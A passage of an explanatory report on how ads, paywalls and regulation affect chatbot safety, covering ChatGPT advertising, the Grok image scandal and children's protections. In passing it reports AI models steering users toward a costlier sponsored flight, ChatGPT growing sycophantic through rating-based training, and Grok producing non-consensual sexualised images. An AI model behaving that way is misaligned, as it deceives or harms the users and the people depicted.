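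Larger models were not reliably safer either. The high-risk rate rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in every country, for example from 10.9 to 28.9 percent in India. Among 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 19.0 to 27.8 percent. GPT-5.1 was one of the models that OpenAI had made warmer after the GPT-4o protests. The warmer tone alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because GPT-5.2 kept it and had lower rates than GPT-5.1 in all four countries, including 13.8 percent in India. This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 Instant was safer, though the result comes from only 30 to 282 conversations per country and may include slower versions of GPT-5.2.

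### No direct test of free and paid safety

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing how safely ChatGPT's free and paid versions answer the same questions. OpenAI's tests and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study both compare one model with another.

A direct comparison would not be difficult. Researchers could send identical health conversations through a free account and a Plus account in the same week, then have doctors grade the answers without knowing which account produced them. If the true high-risk rates were 20 and 25 percent, about 1,100 conversations on each plan would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would have to repeat the test after each major update, because the models change every few months. The conversations in the four-country study end in February 2026, six months before OpenAI made Luna the free default.

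## Advertising as the payment for free ChatGPT

OpenAI made free ChatGPT cheaper to run in December 2025, and on 9 February 2026 it began to earn money from it directly by showing ads to some users in the United States. Sam Altman had called ads a "last resort" in 2024. By January 2026 he hoped ads could be a way to serve the many heavy users who would rather not pay, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*.

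Advertisers are now paying customers of ChatGPT, which most people use for free. Unlike free users, they can stop paying if they dislike how OpenAI runs it.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

Ads appear on the Free plan and on Go, a paid plan. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that advertisers can also reach logged-out users in the United States. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that accounts belonging to people under 18 get no ads. The company identifies these accounts from the age people give and a prediction based on signals such as the times of day they are active and the topics they discuss.

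Ads in ChatGPT normally appear below the answer, with a label. OpenAI is also testing picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

When someone asks ChatGPT for help choosing a mattress, one system writes the answer and a separate one looks for matching ads. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, and a language model also uses the chat to pick candidate ads, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes. Advertisers can supply "context hints" about the conversations they want. If the user has personalisation on, the system may also use past chats, ChatGPT's saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Users in most of Europe did not get personalised ads at first.

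The candidates then compete in what OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. In an invented example, a mattress shop bids $3 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a credit card company bids $5 with a relevance of 0.5:

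Mattress shop: $3 × 0.9 = 2.7

Credit card company: $5 × 0.5 = 2.5

The shop wins despite its lower bid and pays 2.5 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.78, if the user clicks.

### Conversations that carry no ads

OpenAI promised in January to keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) objected that the company had not defined "sensitive". Its hypothetical examples were alcohol ads for a user who wanted to wind down after a stressful day and gambling promotions for one looking for weekend ideas.

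OpenAI's current *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bans ads for alcohol and gambling altogether. It also bans ads in conversations that involve a serious health condition, grief, loneliness, unstable housing or serious financial hardship, or that show an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

Software has to apply these rules, and a passing mention of a sensitive subject doesn't always rule out an ad. For example, OpenAI allows approved US lenders to advertise personal loans. If a user asks ChatGPT to compare loans and mentions having lost a job last month, the software might classify them as a shopper or as a person in hardship. It can also judge only what the user reveals. WeightWatchers has advertised on ChatGPT, and a user with an eating disorder who asks for a low-calorie meal plan without mentioning the illness would look much like any other dieter.

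### From one country to 89

At launch, advertisers paid $60 for every thousand views and had to commit to spending at least $200,000, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. In May OpenAI let US businesses buy ads themselves online. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that the company aimed for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. When ads reached India, a business there could start with 725 rupees a day, about $8.

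The advertiser counts for August and early October come from The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* and MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Countries | Advertisers | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | 1 | A small group | |
| 26 March | 1, with Canada, Australia and New Zealand to follow | | Over $100 million |
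| Late August | Over 40 | About 20,000 | $1 billion |
| 7 October | Over 60 | 60,000 | |
| 21 October | 89 | Over 100,000 | |

OpenAI counts every advertiser that has ever run a campaign, so the number active at any one time is probably lower. The Information reported 83 countries for October, but its own figures (63 in September plus 26 new ones) also add up to 89.

### Which promises an outsider can check

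OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's commitments. Anyone with an account can verify some of them, but others depend on what happens inside the company.

| Promise | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Plus, Pro and organisations' plans have no ads | Yes, by using them |
| Users can always avoid ads | Yes, though on the Free plan this means fewer messages and no image generation |
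| ChatGPT labels ads and keeps them apart from answers | Yes, by looking |
| No ads near sensitive topics | Partly, with test conversations |
| Ads do not influence answers | Partly, by comparing answers |
| Advertisers do not see users' chats | Only to a small extent |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT | No |

Checking whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers is difficult because the influence could enter either when an ad is shown or during training. If the system inserted a sponsor into an answer when it showed the ad, researchers could detect it by asking the same questions from two free accounts, one with ads and one on the free no-ads option. But if OpenAI had trained the model to favour certain companies, both accounts would get the same slanted answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this point, arguing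 that users can't audit answers without access to the training data.

There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either, but models will follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models towards recommending a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most did so. The 2026 paper tested 12 models and found that asking for a comparison table was a simple defence for users. Neither study tested ChatGPT's ads, but they suggest that OpenAI's promise depends on its own restraint, since the models would not reliably refuse.

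Advertisers can also guess what some users are discussing even if OpenAI keeps its privacy promise. An advertiser can aim one ad at conversations about divorce and another at conversations about moving house, and give each its own web link. When someone arrives through the first link, the advertiser can guess, without seeing the chat, that the person was discussing divorce.

OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent that a business sponsors, and the advertiser sees whatever the user types to the agent. That conversation is an ad, so it doesn't contradict the promise about ChatGPT's own answers, but some users may not distinguish the agent's answers from ChatGPT's.

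### What independent tests have found

Emma Lurie and three other researchers published an audit of ChatGPT's ads in August 2026. They created 91 simulated accounts representing different kinds of people and found that accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to see ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. This adds to the gap between plans, since people who can afford Plus already avoid ads. Simulated accounts can show how the system treats a profile, but real users ask different questions and may see a different mix of ads.

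SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, ran 50,006 searches of the kind shoppers make and got an ad on 25.94 percent of them (*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*). An earlier test of 500 questions, in Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up*, got an ad on about one in five.

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that 14.35 percent of the ads in SE Ranking's data were off topic, and that some appeared on prompts about news and politics. Those placements may not have broken OpenAI's rule, which covers political advocacy and campaigning but not every news story. ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source for its answer in 3.63 percent of cases. This is at most weak evidence that ads influence answers, because a large hotel-booking site is a natural source for a question about hotels whether or not it has bought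 an ad.

OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives no figures for either claim.

In September 2025, before ChatGPT had ads, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they make money from user engagement. The order was part of an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions.

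### Whether ads reward heavier use

A Plus subscriber pays the same however much they use ChatGPT, so extra answers only add to OpenAI's costs. Ads change this for free users, because each extra answer is another place to show an ad. This gives OpenAI a reason to prefer a chatbot that keeps people talking over one that answers briefly and suggests they take a break. ChatGPT became more flattering in 2025 partly because OpenAI trained it on users' ratings, and training it on ad clicks or return visits could have a similar effect.

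The way advertisers pay weakens OpenAI's incentive to prolong conversations. OpenAI reported that by the end of August, advertisers in most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as a sale. A user who asks about mattresses and clicks an ad could bring in a few dollars, more than the average user would over a year at August's rate, while one who talks for two hours about a television series may bring in almost nothing. OpenAI therefore has more to gain from conversations that lead to shopping than from long ones in general.

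OpenAI's ad policy also bars ads from conversations that show emotional dependence, so the company earns nothing directly from them. But a person who relies on ChatGPT for company will probably also ask it about shoes and holidays, and those conversations can carry ads. To enforce the rule, OpenAI needs software that recognises unhealthy attachment, but the policy only requires it to remove the ad, not to change how ChatGPT responds to the person.

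### What advertisers can demand

August's $1 billion, divided among about 20,000 advertisers, comes to an average of $50,000 a year each, so the average advertiser brought in as much revenue as 50,000 average users. Some advertisers brought in far more. In SE Ranking's data, one comparison site, BestMoney, bought at least 13.56 percent of all the ads, and Booking.com bought 62.57 percent of the travel ads.

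OpenAI has already responded to advertisers' concerns about where their ads appear. Some advertisers can now list phrases they want to avoid. In October the company said it was developing pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two firms that check whether ads appear in suitable places. Lidiane Jones, who runs Integral Ad Science, said its evaluation would test OpenAI's safeguards across many scenarios without exposing real conversations, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers were promised these outside checks within eight months, and few free users could get OpenAI to agree to the same.

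### The YouTube withdrawals of 2017

Advertisers had used this power on YouTube nine years earlier. In February 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running on extremist videos and could earn money for the people who had posted them. The British government and the UK arm of the advertising group Havas suspended their ads in March. AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson followed in the United States. They wanted Google, YouTube's owner, to keep their ads off such videos and prove that it was doing so.

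Google apologised within days. It tightened its default settings, gave advertisers more control and promised to hire more reviewers. In April it stopped channels with fewer than 10,000 total views from earning ad money. It also agreed to let outside firms, including DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, report on where ads appeared. Advertisers got these changes even though analysts at Nomura estimated that the withdrawals could cost Google only $750 million that year, less than 1 percent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

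Viewers benefited less consistently, because YouTube often removed the ads from an offensive video but left the video up. Pressure from advertisers did sometimes get videos removed. In November 2017, Mars, Adidas and others suspended their ads after reports that the ads were running on videos of children that had drawn predatory comments. YouTube then deleted more than 150,000 videos and turned off comments on over 625,000.

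Advertisers largely ignored other harms that did not embarrass them. Critics had long said that YouTube's recommendations led people towards more extreme videos, but the company did not promise to recommend fewer borderline videos until January 2019. Advertisers also had little reason to object when YouTube tracked children's viewing, because the tracking helped them target ads. The FTC and New York's attorney general took up that problem instead, and in 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle their allegations.

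Advertisers will probably want much the same from ChatGPT. They care a lot about keeping their ads out of conversations about suicide, but less about how well ChatGPT handles those conversations without the ads. In the four-country study of health advice, ChatGPT told a user with severe anaemia to try diet and exercise. Under the current rules, that conversation should carry no ads, so no advertiser would have a reason to complain about the answer.

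ChatGPT's failures are also harder to expose. A reporter could open a YouTube video and photograph the ad on it, but only the user sees a ChatGPT conversation unless they share it. The DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science pilots may partly make up for this if the firms publish their findings rather than report only to advertisers.

### The case for ads and the companies that rejected them

OpenAI argues that ads let people who can't pay use better models with fewer limits. Users who choose its free no-ads option lose messages, image generation and the research tool, which gives some idea of what the others get in exchange for seeing ads. Ads may also have helped pay for the unlimited free text chats introduced in August, though these use a cheaper model. Advertisers pay much more to reach Americans than to reach people in poor countries, so ads in Chicago could help pay for answers in Haiti.

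Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, and ran a Super Bowl commercial that seemed to mock OpenAI's plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic argued in a blog post that if a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can simply explore the causes, while one with ads has to consider whether the moment is also a chance to sell something. It added that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic left open the possibility of changing its policy, and said it would explain why if it did.

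Altman replied that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people." This was unfair, since Claude also has a free tier, but Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and so gives up less revenue than OpenAI would by refusing ads. The pledge also costs Anthropic more as Claude gains free users. The AI search company Perplexity tried ads in 2024 but was phasing them out by early 2026 because its executives feared losing users' trust.

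Other large companies also sell ads around their AI products. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers and has an "ad voice" explain how they relate to the conversation. Google sells ads in its AI search. Users who dislike ads can still switch to Claude, but they have fewer ad-free alternatives than the number of chatbots suggests.

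### India's free year, and then ads

People in India got used to a better ChatGPT plan before they saw the ads that would help pay for it. Willison noted that OpenAI first tried out Go there in August 2025, at 399 rupees a month. In November it began giving new subscribers a free year of Go. Competitors were also giving away paid plans. Perplexity gave its Pro plan to customers of the phone company Airtel, and Google gave customers of Airtel's rival Jio 18 months of its paid Gemini plan.

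OpenAI announced in January 2026 that ChatGPT Go would carry ads. The ads reached India in late August, with more than 50 brands due to start advertising that week, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026). India was ChatGPT's second-largest market, with over 100 million weekly users.

Someone who took the offer on its first day, 4 November 2025, would have had almost ten months without ads and then about ten weeks with them before the free year ended. The user could then pay 399 rupees a month for Go, which had ads, or return to the Free plan, which also had ads unless the user accepted lower limits. Plus had no ads, but it cost 1,999 rupees a month when Go launched, five times as much as Go.

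PPC Land reports that Altman paused work on advertising in December 2025, so OpenAI was already developing ads when it began giving Go away. That doesn't prove it planned the giveaway to build an audience for them. Ads could hardly have repaid the cost, since a year of Go is worth 4,788 rupees, well over 200 times the 22 cents a year that a user outside North America might bring in from ads. OpenAI had more to gain from people who would start paying after a year of saved chats and habits, and the offers from Google and Perplexity gave it a reason to hurry.

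## Grok's image tool: a paywall, national blocks and a European ban

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X introduced a free image-editing feature powered by Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. Users could publicly ask Grok to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and the result appeared in the same thread. Many people used it to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. The people in the photographs had no contract with xAI and often didn't use Grok, so they had no subscription to cancel or setting to change.

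*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that before Grok, people made such images in private with one tool and then spread them somewhere else. On X, a single public post both created the image and spread it.

### How many images Grok made

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The New York Times separately counted 1.8 million, according to heise online's *Analyses*.

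CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had posted and scaled up the result, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). Its estimate of 23,000 for children therefore rests on about 100 images in the sample (23,000 ÷ 4.6 million × 20,000). With so few images, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500.

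The three million estimate depends much more on the definition of "sexualised" than on sampling error. CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as well as those in sexual positions, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. An adult's request for a picture of themselves in a swimsuit would count, so the total is not a count of victims. Even the lower estimate, however, is more than 100,000 images a day.

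### What the paywall changed

On 9 January 2026, Grok's account on X began telling free users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Grok's separate app and website still offered the tool for free. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims and said it made the creation of unlawful images a "premium service". A European Commission spokesman said the Commission did not want to see such images, whether or not the user had paid.

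A paywall deters some people. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate on a whim may not pay for X's Premium plan, which costs $8 a month in the US. Payment also ties an account to a card, which can help police find its owner, and X said the restriction would help hold abusers accountable. A banned user has to pay again to come back.

Anyone willing to pay could still use the same tool on the same photographs. Fontana and colleagues cite an argument from an audit of 43 incidents that the paywall made money from the feature without addressing the risk. The price is also low for a heavy user. In Fontana and colleagues' data, collected after the paywall, the nine most active accounts together made about 310 abusive images in 37 days, an average of roughly 34 each. At $8 a month, that is less than 30 cents an image, and the true cost per image was lower because the researchers saw only a sample.

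X's paywall took a dangerous tool away from Grok's free users. That is easier to defend than Zoom's plan to charge for end-to-end encryption, which would have denied free users a protection. But the people who needed protection in Grok's case were the ones in the photographs. X could have used a free one-time identity check, as Zoom eventually did, and limited what Grok would produce for any user.

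### Tests of the later limits

On 14 January, X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that these applied to subscribers too. Image generation through the account remained a paid feature. X also said it would block the creation of such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

The abuse on X had already declined by then. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that the group's measure of the problem fell below 10 percent by 13–14 January, and infers that X had introduced some safeguards. Since X announced its technical limits only on the 14th, either the paywall had a large effect or the company had tightened its filters before announcing the change. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* also concludes that even basic safeguards can reduce abuse.

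AI Forensics, working with the magazine Wired, found that Grok's own website and app would produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. On 19 January the group was still finding sexualised material of people who appeared to be minors, which it passed to the French authorities.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok by giving it clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so a general-purpose chatbot could have stricter limits than Grok's. The test was small and the reporters wrote the requests themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users succeeded.

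Fontana and colleagues collected ordinary users' public conversations with Grok on X from 19 February to 27 March, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as likely abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the 50,041. Excluding 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

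That share can't be compared with the much higher one in CCDH's sample, about 65 percent, because Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and got one. They have no data from before the limits, so they can't say whether abuse fell, but they show that it continued every week after X had announced both the paywall and the technical limits.

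Repeat requesters made up 20 percent of the 839 users involved but accounted for 56 percent of the cases. CIR also found that prolific accounts produced a substantial share of the abuse on 7 January, and identified at least partial location data for 20 of the worst offenders. X could have suspended such accounts without charging anyone for access.

In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American official still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Clubic also reports that Musk's SpaceX, which had by then taken over xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents. The failure to prevent the images had become a financial risk for the company, although none of the likely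 claimants were customers threatening to leave.

### National blocks and pressure on the app stores

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January under rules that require online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it the next day. The regulator had already sent X and xAI formal notices demanding effective safeguards, and found from their replies that the companies were relying mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok a few days later. All three countries had restored access by early February, after the company gave them assurances about new safeguards.

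Free users have difficulty acting together, but a government can remove a whole country's users in a day by blocking the chatbot. A block also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot harmlessly, and a determined user can evade it with software that hides their location. The three governments gave up their leverage when they lifted the blocks, and the Reuters test in late January suggests that the new safeguards were still weak.

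In the United States, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google on 9 January to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the company had dealt with the abuse. A coalition of 28 advocacy groups made a similar demand on 14 January. Neither the senators nor the groups could compel Apple and Google to act, so they appealed to the stores' own rules against such content. Both apps stayed in the stores, although Apple or Google may have put pressure on the company in private.

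### Investigations in Britain, Europe and the United States

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw, or to block the site.

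The Act covers what people share on X but not everything a chatbot makes. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate illegal images created with the standalone Grok service, because a person talking to a chatbot isn't sharing anything with other users. Its investigation therefore left out the part of Grok with the weakest limits. On 3 February, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into whether X and xAI processed people's personal data lawfully.

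In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a gap in its age checks for pornography. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, said in a letter to a House of Lords committee that month that going through a court does not allow "particularly speedy action". In the letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), he suggested a new power to order a company to take interim steps in an urgent case.

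The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. The Commission had not decided the case by early December.

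In late 2025, outside researchers Fontana and colleagues applied under the EU's Digital Services Act for X's data on Grok, and X refused. They instead collected public posts through their own accounts, which probably broke X's rules.

In the United States, state attorneys general acted first. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images, citing state laws on sexual deepfakes, child abuse material and unfair business practices. On 23 January, 35 attorneys general sent another letter, which like Bonta's was not a court order, asking xAI to remove the existing images, act against the people who made them and let X's users decide whether Grok could edit their photographs. The last request would have given people in the pictures some control, but only if they had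 an X account and found the setting.

### The European ban on nudification apps

The European Union already had rules that victims could use, but they worked badly. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six female members, and four men to deepfake pornography. Some of these links were only search results or pages advertising a tool. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Shultz and colleagues criticize EU law for acting only after the harm, relying on victims to find and report images, and placing its strongest duties on the largest platforms when most of the material was on small sites.

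Reporting an image may also achieve nothing. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported intimate images on X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual, but it quickly removed those reported as copyright violations.

The new ban instead sets a requirement for the product. The Commission first proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in November 2025, before the scandal. Members of the European Parliament added the ban in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and EU institutions agreed on it in May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked the agreement to the outrage over Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December.

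It covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the ban binds three groups:

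- companies that offer a system made for this purpose;
- companies that offer a system without reasonable measures to prevent it;
- those who use a system to make such content.

A general chatbot such as Grok would normally come under the second. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of an adequate safeguard.

The European ban lets a regulator test the tool and act against its provider before anybody has identified a victim. Under the older rules, a woman who found a fake nude of herself had to report every copy to every site that hosted it. Individuals can still complain or go to court, but the provider's duty doesn't depend on their doing so or on whether the tool is free. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* states that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with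 fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

Many of the pictures that CCDH counted showed people in swimwear or underwear, and the ban may not cover these because it refers to "intimate parts". "Reasonable" measures are also harder to define than encryption, because every image model will sometimes fail and the law sets no acceptable failure rate. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

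Small websites may ignore the ban. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the law, but offshore sites with no staff or property in Europe have little reason to fear a fine. The Commission seems to expect this. On the day the ban took effect, it used the DSA to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of such apps. The Commission can fine companies that don't answer, whereas the American senators could only ask Apple and Google for help.

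Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. The DSA could have dealt with Grok on X, and perhaps earlier, because X had to assess risks before launching the feature. But the DSA would not have reached most of the small sites that Shultz and colleagues describe.

### How quickly each of them acted

The table counts days from 29 December, when CCDH's estimate begins.

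| Action | Date | Days | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X restricts the Grok account's images to subscribers | 9 January | 11 | Tool still available free elsewhere at the time |
| Indonesia blocks Grok | 10 January | 12 | Lifted after assurances from the company |
| Ofcom opens its investigation | 12 January | 14 | No provisional finding as of October |
| X announces technical limits | 14 January | 16 | Abuse continued at a lower or unknown rate |
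| California opens its investigation | 14 January | 16 | Letter demanding that xAI stop |
| European Commission opens its investigation | 26 January | 28 | Undecided |
| EU ban applies | 2 December | 338 | Guidelines still in draft |

Grok had made most or all of the estimated three million images before anyone on this list acted. X restricted the tool to subscribers before any country had blocked Grok, so bad publicity and the fear of official action probably explain that step. By the time X announced the technical limits, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation, which may have added to the pressure. Nobody has published an internal account showing how much each of these mattered. It helped that the images were public, because reporters and researchers could count them, which they can't do with private conversations on Grok's website, where the weakest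 limits lasted longest.

There is no public sign that large customers, including US federal agencies, made better image safeguards a condition of using Grok. Each federal agency could buy Grok for less than 50 cents, and GSA, which had arranged the deal, could have suspended it until xAI fixed the image tool. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its case, Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. In early February, advocacy groups including Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to stop agencies from using it.

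Federal agencies had little reason of their own to do so, because they wanted a chatbot for their staff and the victims were members of the public. But GSA could act quickly when the president told it to, as when it suspended Claude at the end of February.

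## Children's use of chatbots: parental controls, school bans and lawsuits

Children, like the people in Grok's pictures, usually have no buyer to negotiate protections for them. A child can rarely sign a binding contract and seldom has a credit card, so any protection has to come from parents, schools, courts, legislators or the vendor.

Many children use chatbots, some for personal matters. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12 percent of US teenagers had used one for emotional support or advice. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that more than a third of American 9-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion app.

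### Controls for parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls for all ChatGPT users in September 2025. A parent sends the teenager an invitation, and the controls start working once the teenager accepts. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and stop OpenAI from training on the teenager's conversations.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the default settings. A filter that reduces sensitive content is on, as is training on the teenager's conversations. Time limits and study mode, which gives hints and questions instead of finished answers, are off. Parents can't read the conversations. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

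Linked parents may also get alerts. If OpenAI's software detects possible self-harm, trained staff review the case before the company contacts the parent. In 2026 OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating and about accounts it closes because of violence.

When the parental controls launched, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025) called them the most effective way for parents to get teenagers into an age-appropriate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI now relies less on parents for this, because since August 2026 it has automatically placed people in a teen mode if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The mode covers both free and paid personal plans, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

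In March 2025 Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, began offering parents a weekly summary of how long their child spent on the app and with which characters. That October it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited their chats to two hours a day, then removed the feature for them by 25 November. They could still make stories and videos with the characters.

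### How age prediction works

A teen mode protects only the teenagers it can identify, and many children give a false date of birth. OpenAI therefore began using age prediction in January 2026. The software estimates age from the person's stated age, habits and topics, and from how long the account has existed. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teen protections, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The software also helps keep ads away from minors.

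The software can mistake a teenager for an adult or an adult for a teenager, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Suppose that 100,000 of a million accounts belong to teenagers. The error rates below are invented:

| Setting | Teenagers missed | Adults put in teen mode |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of teenagers, wrongly flags 5% of adults | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Finds 95% of teenagers, wrongly flags 10% of adults | 5,000 | 90,000 |

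The stricter setting misses half as many teenagers but wrongly puts twice as many adults in teen mode. Even at the looser setting, a third of the people in teen mode are adults, because adult users far outnumber teenage ones.

Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors have a reason to correct the error. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that they can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults who resented having to prove their age. OpenAI also has a reason to correct the error, because it loses the advertising revenue these adults would bring in.

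A teenager whom the software misclassifies as an adult has little reason to report the error. If the teenager's account is linked to a parent's, ChatGPT also removes the parental controls and stops the alerts. It notifies the parent, but the teenager must verify their age to restore the teen protections and must accept a new invitation before the parent can relink the accounts.

OpenAI's explanations give no error rates. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, spent many days testing accounts registered to adults. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. The test shows that stating one's age in a conversation may not be enough to trigger the switch. It can't show how often OpenAI misses real teenagers, because the testers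 may have used the accounts at times or in ways typical of adults.

### How many parents use the controls

There appears to be no public count of parents who have linked their ChatGPT accounts to a teenager's. Older figures from social media suggest the share of teenagers with linked accounts could be small. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. Snapchat's chief executive told the Senate in January 2024 that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and that parents had linked to about 400,000 of their accounts, or 2 percent. Chatbots may worry parents more than those apps did, but if ChatGPT's rate were also 2 percent, even a perfect alert system would reach only one in 50 families whose teenagers use it.

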